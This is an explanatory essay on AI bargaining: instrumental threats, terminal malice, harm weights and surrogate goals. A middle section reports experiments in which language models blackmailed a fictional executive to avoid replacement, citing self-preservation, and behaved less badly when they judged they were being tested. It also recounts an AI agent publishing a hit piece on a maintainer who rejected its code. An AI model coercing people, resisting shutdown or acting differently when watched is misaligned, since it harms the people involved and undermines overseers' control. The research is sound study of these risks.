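# Instrumental Threats, Terminal Malice and Surrogate Goals in AI Bargaining

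## Threats, and why some are carried out

A threat is an announcement by one agent that it will harm another unless the other gives it something. People, firms and states often bargain with threats, and some researchers who study advanced AI expect AI systems to do the same once they negotiate over valuable resources on someone's behalf. The ways to defuse a threat depend on what the threatening agent wants. Usually it wants a concession and threatens harm to get it, but it could also value the harm itself. Two proposals for making AI bargaining less destructive rest on this difference. Surrogate goals give an AI system a harmless extra goal for others to threaten. Safe Pareto improvements are a wider class of changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off.

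The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of threats in the 1950s and gave it its classic form in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960). *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), which Daniel Ellsberg first delivered as a lecture in March 1959, reduces a threat to a game in which the victim either resists or complies and the threatener either accepts the answer or punishes the victim.

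Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* retells an example that Ellsberg took from a newspaper. In December 1958 a woman handed a New York bank teller a note saying that she had acid in a glass and would throw it in his face unless he put the money in a bag. He gave her $3,420. The woman is called the threatener, the teller is the target, and the money is her demand. If he had refused and she had thrown the acid, she would have executed the threat.

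Whether the teller chose well depends on how much he minded each outcome. Economists express this as utility, a number assigned to each outcome so that an agent prefers the option with the higher probability-weighted average. Casselman puts the teller's loss at 0 if he refuses and nothing happens, 20 if he hands over the money and 100 if she throws the acid at him. If he thinks she will throw it with probability q, his expected loss is 100q if he refuses and 20 if he complies, so he should comply when q is above 1/5. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk, and the threatener has to push the target's estimate of q above it.

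### A threat worth 30

Suppose a threatener demands 30 from a target. If the target refuses, the threatener can do 100 of harm to the target at a cost of 10 to itself. The utilities of two agents have no natural common unit, so it is simplest to read these figures as the sums of money that each side would regard as equivalent to its own gains or losses.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
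| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Target gives in | +30 | −30 |
| Target refuses, threatener executes | −10 | −100 |
| Target refuses, threatener lets it pass | 0 | 0 |

These payoffs meet the conditions for extortion in the Alignment Forum post *Extortion and trade negotiations*. The threatener does best if the target surrenders, but surrendering leaves the target worse off than without the threat. Carrying out the threat is worse for the threatener than dropping it or never making it.

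The last condition makes execution puzzling. Once the target has refused, the threatener gets −10 if it carries out the threat and 0 if it doesn't, and it has lost the 30 either way. A threatener that considers only future consequences will therefore not carry out the threat. A target that understands this will refuse, and a threatener that expects this refusal will not make the threat. On this reasoning, threats of this type should never occur, let alone be carried out.

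Schelling distinguished threats from announcements that merely inform. A country that says it will fight if invaded is describing what it would want to do anyway. The harder case is a threat to do something that the threatener has no incentive to do "either before the event or after". Strikes and wars have the same structure on a larger scale. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) pointed out that as long as both sides lose something by fighting, both would have done better to agree on the eventual settlement beforehand. This holds even if one side expects to gain more from the war than it loses, because a bargain could still have avoided the losses. He made an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake.

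### Binding oneself

A threatener can make a threat credible through commitment, which means binding its own future conduct in a way that others can verify or have reason to believe. Schelling's example is a man who wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house, and he shows the bet to the seller. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. The buyer has improved his position by making higher prices worse for himself, because the seller must now accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

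A threatener can do the same. If it must forfeit 15 whenever it lets a refusal pass but loses only 10 by carrying out the threat, it does better to carry it out, and the target has reason to believe it will. Ellsberg lists putting up a forfeit as one of four techniques. The others are binding oneself irrevocably, leaving the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, and appearing or being irrational. Schelling also mentioned pretending to be vengeful, and added that this option is probably most available to people who really are.

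Delegation is another way to make a threat credible, and the one that matters most for AI. A principal, the person or body whose interests are at stake, can hand the bargaining to a delegate. Schelling saw two advantages in this. The principal can give the delegate instructions that are hard to change and visible to the other side. The delegate can also have incentives of its own. For example, an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has a reputation to protect for future accidents.

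AI delegates could take both advantages further. In April 2026 Anthony DiGiovanni set out a research agenda on AI conflict for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an institute that studies worst-case outcomes of advanced AI. He suggests that powerful AIs might make credible commitments by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. The other side could then check that a subagent has no discretion, which a human negotiator can only claim. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that people may already find nuclear threats more credible when automated systems back them, because humans then have less control.

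How good a bargain is a commitment for the threatener? Say the threatener has bound itself to execute after any refusal, and the target gives in with probability p. The threatener then expects

30p − 10(1 − p) = 40p − 10,

which is positive when p is greater than 1/4. In general, for a demand d and a cost of execution c, threatening pays when p exceeds c/(c + d). The threshold is low here because the harm is cheap to inflict compared with what the threatener hopes to collect. At p = 0.3 it should go ahead, even though it will end up executing seven times in ten. Execution can follow in up to three cases out of four before the policy starts to lose money.

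That calculation does not include the target's 100. A threatener that wants only the concession cares how much damage it does only to the extent that the prospect of more damage makes the target more likely to concede.

### Why the target refuses

Commitment alone does not explain why threats are carried out. A target that knew for certain that the threatener had bound itself would compare a loss of 30 with a loss of 100, and pay. Then p would be 1 and no threat would ever be carried out. Schelling stated the general rule that the more certain it is that the threatener would carry out the threat after a refusal, the less likely it is that it will have to. So whenever an instrumental threat ends in harm, something must have caused a bound threatener to face a target that refused anyway.

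A threat may be carried out because the target had also committed itself. According to Schelling, the best defence against a threat is to do the forbidden thing before anyone makes the threat, and the next best is to commit oneself to doing it. A threatener who sees that commitment in time has no reason to proceed. But if the threatener misses it and commits to the threat, both sides are bound and the threat will be carried out. Schelling imagined a society in which certain words make any offer absolutely binding. Face to face, whoever speaks first wins. By post, however, an offer binds its author when signed but reaches the other side days later, so both may sign before reading the other's letter and end up with no deal, though neither acted stupidly.

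If some targets have locked in a policy of never paying, and the threatener cannot tell which, p can also be read as the share that have not. As long as more than a quarter of targets would pay, the threatener benefits from threatening all of them and punishing those that refuse.

DiGiovanni describes the AI version of the crossed letters. Two AIs contest a resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. Each AI can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, and both lock in 60% during that delay. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can give way.

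An obvious fix is an escape clause, under which an AI demands 60% but backs down if the other side turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. But if the other side sees or expects this clause, it can demand 60% without risk because it knows who will yield. Each AI may therefore reason that flexibility invites exploitation and keep its demand unconditional, and if both do, they again have incompatible commitments. The strength of this argument depends on what each side can observe. During the delay, neither side can read the other's clause, so an exploiter must guess what sort of agent it faces, and a wrong guess leads to conflict. But the guess is easy if an agent has a reputation for backing down, which is enough to make the clause a disadvantage.

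After the target refuses, both sides would like to undo the threatener's commitment, since, as Schelling observed, "only the commitment exists to motivate fulfillment". But they disagree about how to undo it, because different ways lead to different settlements. The threatener also has to back down without showing that its commitments are worthless. A careful threatener will have made backing down difficult in advance, since any loophole that the target can see weakens the threat. An auditable AI delegate is convincing because the target can verify that it has no such loophole, which also means that it cannot relent after a refusal.

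### Bluffs, mistakes and reputations

A target may also refuse because it doubts that the threatener is bound at all. With the figures above, the target's critical risk is 30/100. If it puts the chance of execution at 20%, it expects to lose 20 by refusing and 30 by giving in, so it refuses, and sometimes the threat is carried out. A threatener who is bound can't remove the doubt just by saying so, because a bluffer would say the same thing. Fearon made this problem the core of his account of war. Leaders have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it to get better terms, so even honest statements are hard to believe. He found miscalculation alone an unsatisfactory explanation, since two sides that merely lacked information could exchange it and avoid the war.

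Miscalculation can persist despite extensive communication, at least between language models. Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On every turn, each model forecast its rival's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Actions matched announcements about 70% of the time overall, but only half the time for Gemini. In one game, GPT-5.2 built up a record of restraint against Gemini over 18 turns. On turn 19, Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold, but GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents then turned into all-out nuclear war.

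Across the tournament, threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that AI delegates will settle, but the design may explain some of it. Every game produced a winner and a loser, so conceding brought a model closer to losing, whereas in most real bargains both sides can do better than they would by fighting. A low rate of compliance also doesn't by itself make threats a bad policy, since a threatener with the payoffs in the table would still gain if targets gave in only a third of the time.

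Some targets refuse because they don't trust the threatener to leave them alone after they pay. A threat works only if it carries an implicit promise to spare a target that complies, and Schelling stressed that such promises can be as hard to make believable as threats. A target that expects to hand over 30 today and face another demand tomorrow has less reason to pay. Fearon describes a similar problem between states, which may fight because one of them could not be trusted to keep to a settlement that both would prefer to war.

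Unlike all of these, reputation can make it worthwhile to carry out a threat. The table covers a single encounter, but a threatener that expects to face other targets, or the same one again, may accept the loss of 10 from execution in order to gain more from later threats. Each later threat is worth 40p − 10, so if a demonstration raises p by 0.1, every later threat is worth 4 more, and three of them are enough to make up for the loss. Schelling's insurance company sues for this reason. He also noted that the audience for the demonstration can be the target itself, when the two will meet again over other matters. The threatener still wants concessions and would stop if the harm no longer helped it get them, although to someone who sees only the one encounter, it seems to do harm at a loss and for no purpose.

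### The concession and the executed harm

A target can lose by paying, or by refusing and suffering the harm. When p is 1/2, the target in the example expects to lose 15 through concessions and 50 through execution. Execution remains the larger expected loss until p passes about 0.77. Payment transfers 30 from the target to the threatener, but when the threatener executes the threat, the target loses 100, the threatener loses 10, and no one gains.

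Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, bases his proposal on this separation. In his example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob will kill her unless she pays. Losing the money and enriching an extortionist is bad for Alice, but dying is far worse. Baumann expects the same imbalance in AI systems, possibly in a more extreme form. If a system controls important resources and acts on what it has inferred about human preferences, another system that wants to extort it might look for the most effective way to violate those preferences, such as killing people.

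He says explicitly that a surrogate goal would not stop Alice from losing money to Bob, and that preventing this needs other measures. The safe Pareto improvements that DiGiovanni favours likewise leave each side's demands unchanged and reduce the harm from a failed negotiation. In the example, both proposals are meant to reduce the 50, not the 15.

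## Harm as a means and harm as an end

The threatener in the example wants 30 and has no use for the 100 in damage. Its harm is instrumental, meaning that it does or threatens harm only to get something else. An agent with terminal malice values harm for its own sake, but it could send the target the same message.

An agent that harms as a means differs from one that harms as an end in whether it would still do the harm if the target did not mind it, or if it already had what it wanted.

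For a threat, the answer to both questions is no. In the New York bank case, the woman's note would have been useless if the teller had not feared acid, and throwing the acid once she had the money would have gained her nothing more.

Much harm is only a by-product of taking something the agent wants. A company that diverts a river to its fields may ruin the fishermen downstream. It would still divert the river if they did not mind, but not if it already had enough water.

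A malicious person wants to cause harm for its own sake. Someone who burns down a barn to hurt his neighbour would lose interest if the neighbour didn't care about the barn. He may also demand money, but getting it would not remove his reason for starting the fire.

Revenge is harder to classify. A man slashes the tyres of a driver who ran over his dog. He values the driver's loss for its own sake, but wishes no harm to other drivers. His malice is terminal but conditional, so one also has to ask whether he would do it if the driver had never wronged him. To an observer, revenge resembles punishment meant as a deterrent. But a shopkeeper who prosecutes every thief to deter others would not bother if no other thief could ever hear of it, whereas the avenger would still slash the tyres if nobody else could find out.

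| Case | If the target did not mind | If the agent already had what it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | No harm | No harm |
| By-product | Harm | No harm |
| Malice | No harm | Harm |
| Revenge | No harm | Harm only if the target has wronged the agent |

### Forms of spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines a spiteful agent as one that is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. An agent with generalized spite values frustrating others, whoever they are. A vengeful agent values harming those it believes have wronged it or broken some norm. An agent with group-specific spite targets anyone associated with a particular group. The definition excludes an agent that punishes for instrumental reasons, like the shopkeeper.

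According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a general wish to do great harm to others, whatever they have done, is rare in people. Hostility to outsiders is more widespread and seems to have played a large part in genocides. The wish to punish wrongdoing is found everywhere and often goes beyond deterrence. The institute cites a review by Jackson and colleagues, who report that people setting a punishment care more about whether it fits the offence than whether it prevents another. In laboratory games, people also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again.

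Frustrating a preference is different from causing suffering. If the target wants a forest to outlive it, an agent that fells the forest after the target's death frustrates this preference without causing the target any pain. An agent that wants suffering could cause it by hurting an animal with hardly any preferences about the future, or by giving an addict what he asks for. The distinction matters for surrogate goals because frustrating one is meant to cause no suffering.

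### The harm weight

One number can express how much an agent values harm. Let g be everything the agent gains or loses apart from the harm itself, and let L be the target's loss. The agent's utility is

U = g + sL,

where s is the harm weight. For a purely instrumental threatener s is 0. If s is 0.2, every unit the target loses is worth 0.2 to the agent. A negative s describes an agent that dislikes hurting others. For a vengeful agent, s is not constant: it is 0 until the target does something the agent resents, and positive afterwards.

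The table applies this to the threat worth 30. If the target refuses, the vengeful threatener resents it and its harm weight rises from 0 to 0.2.

| Outcome | Instrumental (s = 0) | Malicious (s = 0.2) | Vengeful (s = 0.2 after a refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target pays, threatener spares it | 30 | 36 | 30 |
| Target pays, threatener harms it anyway | 20 | 46 | 20 |
| Target refuses, threatener executes | −10 | 10 | 10 |
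| Target refuses, threatener lets it pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For instance, when the malicious threatener carries out its threat after a refusal, it loses 10 and the target loses 100, so the threatener's payoff is −10 + 0.2 × 100 = 10.

The instrumental, malicious and vengeful threateners all do better if the target pays than if it refuses, so any of them could sensibly say "pay or I hurt you". They differ in what they want to do after a refusal. The instrumental threatener would rather drop the matter, and will carry out the threat only if it has committed itself to doing so. The malicious and vengeful threateners want to carry it out, so they need no commitment. In Schelling's terms, they are only informing the target of what they would do anyway.

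After a payment, only the malicious threatener still wants to do the harm. It would get 46 if it took the money and struck anyway, and 36 if it kept its side of the bargain. A target that knew this would have little reason to pay, so a malicious threatener that hopes to collect from others has a motive to pass for an instrumental one by sparing those who pay. An instrumental threatener that has committed to its threat spares those who pay and punishes those who refuse, as the vengeful one does. Even a full record of whom a threatener spared and whom it hurt can therefore be consistent with both s = 0 and s above 0.

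Asking what a threatener would do once its demand is met can also miss weak malice. With s at 0.05, the threatener loses 10 by carrying out the harm and gains only 5 from it, so once it has its money it leaves the target alone, just as it would if s were 0. Detecting a small harm weight requires asking what the agent would do if it could carry out the harm without losing anything.

### Blackmail by language models

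In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published experiments in which AI models threatened a person to avoid being replaced. Each of 16 models from several developers played Alex, an AI system that monitors email at a fictional firm and can send messages without approval. Alex had instructions to serve American interests. From the emails it learned that the firm was adopting a more global outlook and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, would shut Alex down at 5 p.m. that day and replace it with a system that had the opposite aims. It also learned that Johnson was having an affair.

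The experimenters did not tell any model to blackmail Johnson, but they closed off the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change his mind, that the rest of the board was out of reach, and that any successor would make the same decision. The experimenters ran each model 100 times.

In a second version, the models had no assigned goal and the replacement shared the old system's priorities, so the models faced replacement but no conflict over goals. A control version removed both the replacement and that conflict but left the affair in the emails.

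| Model | Goal conflict and replacement | Replacement only | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |

The control results count against generalized spite. Every model knew a secret that could wreck a man's marriage and had an easy way to send it, but none used it for blackmail. A strong, unconditional wish to harm people would probably have shown up here, although a weak one might not have overcome the models' safety training.

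GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 blackmailed in most runs when the system replacing them would work against their goal, and almost never when it would pursue the same goal. This is what one would expect if the threat was a means to the goal, and it suggests that neither model was taking revenge for being replaced.

The same comparison is largely inconclusive for Claude Opus 4, whose blackmail rate fell only from 96% to 86%. Some models in this condition wrote that nobody could verify the new system's priorities, and others that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a drive for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. Resentment would produce the same rates. The control removed both what the model could gain by blackmail and what it might hold against Johnson, so comparing the rates can't distinguish a threat from revenge.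 An experiment could distinguish them by letting the model discover the affair only after its replacement could no longer be stopped. Exposing Johnson would then bring no benefit, so a purely instrumental agent would leave him alone.

In their written reasoning, the models mostly treat the affair as leverage. GPT-4.5, for example, called using it the best strategic move with minutes left. In some runs the model did the harm without making a demand, so Johnson could not have averted it by giving in. This looks more like malice, but the models' plans show that the harm was still a means. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once wrote to Johnson's wife, posing as an automated security alert, so that a crisis at home would distract him from the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Flash told all the employees, reasoning that Johnson might lose his credibility and perhaps his job.

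This evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action. The scenario also presented the affair and the shutdown together in a short set of emails, which may have led models to connect them. When the experimenters asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was being evaluated.

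A later experiment produced behaviour closer to revenge. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identified patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion words, and tested the effect of artificially strengthening them in similar scenarios. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed in 22% of runs without this interference. Strengthening "desperate" raised the rate, as did a moderate amount of "anger". With a large amount of "anger", the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. An agent that wanted only to stop the shutdown would normally keep the secret for as long as it could use it as a threat. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same thing for a strategic reason, and strong interference may simply make a model plan badly. The experiment shows that altering a model's internal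 state can move it from threatening harm to doing it, but it doesn't show that the model values the harm.

One real incident is just as ambiguous. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an autonomous AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human who understands the change to be involved in any new code. The agent responded by publishing an article about him. Shambaugh's account, reproduced in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), calls it an angry hit piece. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. But the agent attacked after the rejection and did the harm before he had any chance to give in, which would also be consistent with revenge. The test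 would be whether the agent would still have published the article if he could no longer accept the code.

### Later models

Only some developers' models have since stopped blackmailing in tests. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the evaluation. The company now thinks that the behaviour came mostly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and that its later safety training did too little to discourage it. That safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools to act with.

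*From 8B to Frontier* (2026) covers 22 models from nine developers in the same scenario. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two recent versions of Claude Opus blackmailed in 0–1% of runs, even when the instructions said that no human would review their actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%. Some models may have scored low because they recognized a well-known test, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly identified the scenario as one. Lynch and colleagues also found that newer models, including Claude and GPT models, acted against their instructions in other simulated settings.

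These rates measure how readily a model will use harm as a means, which is different from s. A model with s = 0 may blackmail in 99% of runs if nothing restrains it. If training has taught a model to refuse in situations that look like this one, it may score zero even when its s is positive.

### People who destroy money

Economists have measured the value people place on harm more directly, by removing the demand. In a money-burning game, one participant can destroy another's money but gets no money for doing so, so the destruction can't be a threat in the sense of the example. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies of this and related games, with about 24,000 participants, and found that people destroyed some of another's earnings in roughly 30% of cases.

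*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) describes an experiment designed to remove every ordinary reason for harming another person. Forty students in the Netherlands earned money by rating advertisements, and after each round they could destroy part of an anonymous partner's earnings at no cost. Both partners could expect to earn the same. When the partner could see who was responsible, 8.5% of decisions involved destruction. When partners also lost random amounts by chance, so that deliberate destruction could pass for bad luck, 39.4% did. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute this to pleasure in being nasty, but concede that some participants may have destroyed money because they expected their partner to do the same to them.

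Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, designed an experiment to separate these motives. Each of their 300 students decided, again at no cost, whether to burn half of a partner's money when the partner's choice was unknown, when the partner had chosen to burn, when the partner had chosen not to, and when the partner was richer but had no choice to make. Someone who burns in every case values the partner's loss, or at least coming out ahead, whatever the partner does, while someone who burns only if the partner burned is reciprocating.

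Only five students (1.7%) burned in every situation. Another 45% were reciprocal, 6% burned to even out unequal payoffs, and 45.3% never burned at all. Because burning was free, even a slight unconditional taste for harm should have shown up. The students also burned no more when they could hide it, although the sample was large enough to detect an effect of the size found in earlier work. Pairs in Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment stayed together for eight to ten rounds, while these students made one-off decisions, which may explain part of the difference. The harm weight s was above 0 in all circumstances for very few students, but it became positive for nearly half once their partner had shown hostility.

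Free destruction can show whether s is positive, but measuring how large it is requires making participants pay to destroy. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, had 116 people at Warwick University play in groups of four. They first won or lost money by betting, and two in each group, chosen arbitrarily by alphabetical order, openly received extra money. Everyone could then destroy the others' money by giving up some of their own, at a price between 0.02 and 0.25 for each unit destroyed. In all, 62.5% of participants did so, destroying 48.7% of the average participant's earnings. The amount destroyed hardly changed as the price rose from 0.02 to 0.1, and dropped noticeably only at 0.25.

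If a person pays 0.1 to destroy one unit of someone else's money and gets nothing else from it, their harm weight towards the victim is at least 0.1, with loss measured in money. But the burning depended on the victim. Participants mostly destroyed more of the richest people's money, and those who had received no gift cared whether the others had won their money by betting or been given it. The participants' harm weights probably reflected envy and a sense of unfairness more than a general wish to do damage.

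The threatener in the example also faces a price of 0.1, since it gives up 10 to do 100 of harm. If it felt about its target as these participants felt about the people whose money they burned at that price, it would carry out the threat even without a prior commitment. However, the experiment involved only a few pounds, so it is weak evidence of how much people would pay to do serious harm.

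## Deterring and paying off an agent that values harm

Two obvious ways to stop an agent from doing harm are to penalize the harm and to pay the agent to hold back. On a pessimistic view, both work on instrumental harm but not on malice.

1. An agent holds back from a harm only if holding back leaves it better off than doing the harm.
2. Others can bring this about with a penalty for the harm or a payment for restraint.
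3. An instrumental threatener gains nothing from the harm itself, so a modest penalty or payment is enough.
4. For a malicious agent the harm is itself a gain, and nothing that others can offer or take away is worth as much.
5. So others can deter or buy off an instrumental threatener, but not a malicious agent.

Premises 1 and 2 apply to any agent that weighs costs against benefits, even badly. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) answers the claim that terrorists are too irrational to deter by pointing out that deterrence only requires costs and benefits to have enough influence on their decisions.

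Premise 3 holds in the running example. An instrumental threatener loses 10 by carrying out its threat, so unless it has committed itself, that loss is reason enough to stop. If it has committed to forfeit 15 for letting a refusal pass, a penalty of more than 5 for carrying out the threat makes backing down the better choice. If its commitment is irrevocable, the penalty has to deter it before it commits, by making the threat unprofitable. When half of all targets give in, a threat is worth 10 on average, and a penalty of more than 20 for each execution turns that into an average loss.

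Premise 4 is the doubtful one. In his 1966 chapter *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling wrote that coercion requires interests that are not absolutely opposed. "If his pain were our greatest delight and our satisfaction his greatest woe", the two sides would simply go on hurting each other. For coercion to be possible, he wrote, the coercer must get little satisfaction from the victim's pain compared with what the victim can do for the coercer, and the victim must prefer complying to suffering the pain. Both conditions concern relative size, and an agent can value harm while valuing something else more.

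### How much malice is too much

The harm weight s makes the comparison exact under a few assumptions. The two sides meet once, payment passes from target to threatener without loss, and the threatener keeps its word. The threatener's enjoyment rises in proportion to the harm, as in the economist David Levine's model of social preferences, which *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) describes as adding other people's weighted payoffs to an agent's own. For now, assume also that the threatener enjoys only the threatened injury and doesn't care whether the target loses money.

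Doing the harm is then worth 100s − 10 to the threatener.

- Above s = 0.1 this is positive, so the threatener would do the harm even if it had nothing to demand.
- Above s = 0.4 it is more than 30, so the threatener would rather do the harm than take the 30 and abstain.
- Above s = 1.1 it is more than 100. The target would not pay more than 100 to avoid a loss of 100, so no payment it would rationally make is enough.

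A deterrent penalty must also exceed 100s − 10, which is 10 when s = 0.2 and 190 when s = 2.

The two higher thresholds change if the threatener also enjoys the target's loss of money. A payment of P is then worth P(1 + s) to the threatener, and the smallest payment that buys restraint is (100s − 10)/(1 + s). This is why a payment of 30 was worth 36 to the malicious threatener in the earlier payoff table.

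| Harm weight s | Penalty needed | Payment needed if only the injury counts | Payment needed if any loss counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | none | none |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 30 | 21 |
| 1.1 | 100 | 100 | 48 |
| 2 | 190 | 190 (more than the target would pay) | 63 |

On this second reading, a payment of 30 is enough until s reaches about 0.57. However malicious the threatener is, the payment needed stays below 100, because a payment of 100 would hurt the target exactly as much as the injury and also give the threatener the money. So an agent that enjoys every kind of loss is easier to buy off than one that wants a particular injury.

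It also follows that malice on one side is not enough for absolute opposition. In Schelling's sentence, the target also hates the threatener's satisfaction. If both have a harm weight of 1 and count any loss, any gain to one is an equal loss to the other, and no bargain can suit both. A target that only wants to avoid being hurt isn't in that position, though it may still fail to find a bargain, because it can't offer enough or because the threatener wants a kind of injury unlike the loss from any payment.

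### Agents with a price

Penalties can deter agents that payments can't. A target won't pay more than it stands to lose, but a penalty can be as large as anything the agent has to lose. Trager and Zagorcheva consider terrorists who will die for their cause and so don't fear for their lives or property. They argue that states can still deter many such groups by putting the groups' political goals at risk. Their main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of its local aims on the condition that it refuse to work with al-Qaida. The case shows that an agent with a strong motive can still be deterred if it has another goal that others can obstruct. It doesn't test whether this works against malice, because the group wanted political change and did not necessarily value suffering.

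A penalty too small to prevent harm may still reduce it. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that a state can sometimes deter large attacks by tacitly tolerating small ones. Take a threatener with s = 0.5, for which the full harm is worth 40. Suppose it could instead do 30 of harm and lose 3 by doing so, which would be worth 12. A penalty of 30 on only the full harm reduces the value of that harm to 10, so the threatener chooses the lesser harm. Without the lesser option, preventing the full harm would take a penalty of more than 40.

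An agent may also stop valuing further harm past some point. If a threatener with s = 2 stops caring once the target has lost 30, doing the full harm is worth 2 × 30 − 10 = 50 to it instead of 190, and the target could afford to pay more than that. If the threatener instead stops valuing money past some point, paying it off becomes harder, because it still values further harm but not further payments.

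Proposals for dealing with misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, use similar reasoning, though they are not about malice. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* points out that developers could easily satisfy an AI that wanted only a high score from its grader. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that modest payments could secure the cooperation of an AI that prefers a safe gain to a gamble on a much larger one. People can credibly promise small payments because they can easily afford them and a record of past payments builds trust. A mildly malicious AI with such preferences might take the same deal. But satiation might fail even without malice, because AIs vastly more powerful than humanity might take control even if they wanted only something cheap.

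Premise 4 therefore holds only for an agent that values the harm more than anything others could offer or take away. Such an agent might have a very high s, put harm above every other goal so that no finite s describes it, or have nothing left to lose. Most of the malice that experimenters have measured in people is much weaker. A person who pays 0.1 to destroy a unit of someone else's money, but stops when the price reaches 0.25, could be deterred or paid off.

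### Why spite makes conflict more attractive

Malice too weak to cause harm by itself can still make threats more dangerous. At s = 0.05, the threatener loses 5 by executing instead of 10. A threat is then worth 30p − 5(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 1/7, whereas the purely instrumental threatener needed p above 1/4. So the slightly malicious threatener will threaten a population in which five out of six targets refuse, and will carry out the threat against those who do.

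According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, spite makes an agent less averse to conflict. When fighting destroys resources on both sides, the spiteful agent minds its own losses less because the other side has suffered too. Winning also becomes more rewarding because it leaves the opponent with a smaller share.

Suppose two AIs dispute a resource worth 100, which they could split equally or fight over, losing 10 each in the fight. An AI with no spite prefers fighting to an equal split only if its chance of winning is above 60%. Now suppose the AI has a harm weight of 0.2 and counts any loss to its opponent, whatever the cause. Compared with the split, winning gives it 50 more of the resource, plus 10 in value because the opponent gets 50 less. Losing is worse by the same 10 because the opponent gets 50 more. At even odds these effects cancel out, but the AI also values the opponent's loss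 of 10 from fighting at 2, so fighting is 8 worse than a split instead of 10 worse. Spite adds more to the value of fighting as the odds improve, and the AI prefers to fight once its chance of winning passes about 57%.

The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that this doesn't prove spite makes conflict more harmful overall. Opponents may concede more to an AI that they know is willing to fight, and may offer worse deals to one that seems less spiteful. The center expects the second effect to be small, partly because other agents may lack the information to judge how spiteful an AI is. But according to the center's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, private information can lead rational agents to fight, including information about how bad an agent considers conflict to be. An opponent that doesn't know an AI is spiteful will offer what would satisfy an ordinary agent, and the AI may fight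 rather than accept.

### What happens when targets pay

Paying malicious agents not to do harm gives other agents a reason to look malicious. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that being thought fully rational and in control of oneself does not always help. His example is a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who supplies anarchists with explosives. The London police know what he does but leave him alone because they believe he would blow himself up along with anyone who tried to arrest him.

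Imitators can make paying a bad policy. Suppose a payment of 30 buys off any malicious claimant, and the other claimants are uncommitted instrumental agents that would do nothing if refused. Paying everyone costs the target 30 per claimant, while refusing everyone costs it 100 per malicious claimant and nothing for the rest. Paying is therefore better only while more than 30% of claimants are malicious, and each payment lowers that share by encouraging more imitators.

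Offering less leads to a different problem. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) models a government that can't tell moderate terrorists from hardliners. If the government makes generous offers, moderates gain by posing as hardliners. If it makes modest ones, only moderates accept, and the hardliners turn to violence. The same thing can happen in the example if some agents have s = 0.2 and will abstain for just over 10, while others have s = 0.4 and want just over 30. The target loses less on average with the smaller offer as long as fewer than two in nine agents are of the more malicious type, but all the agents who then go on to do harm will be of that type.

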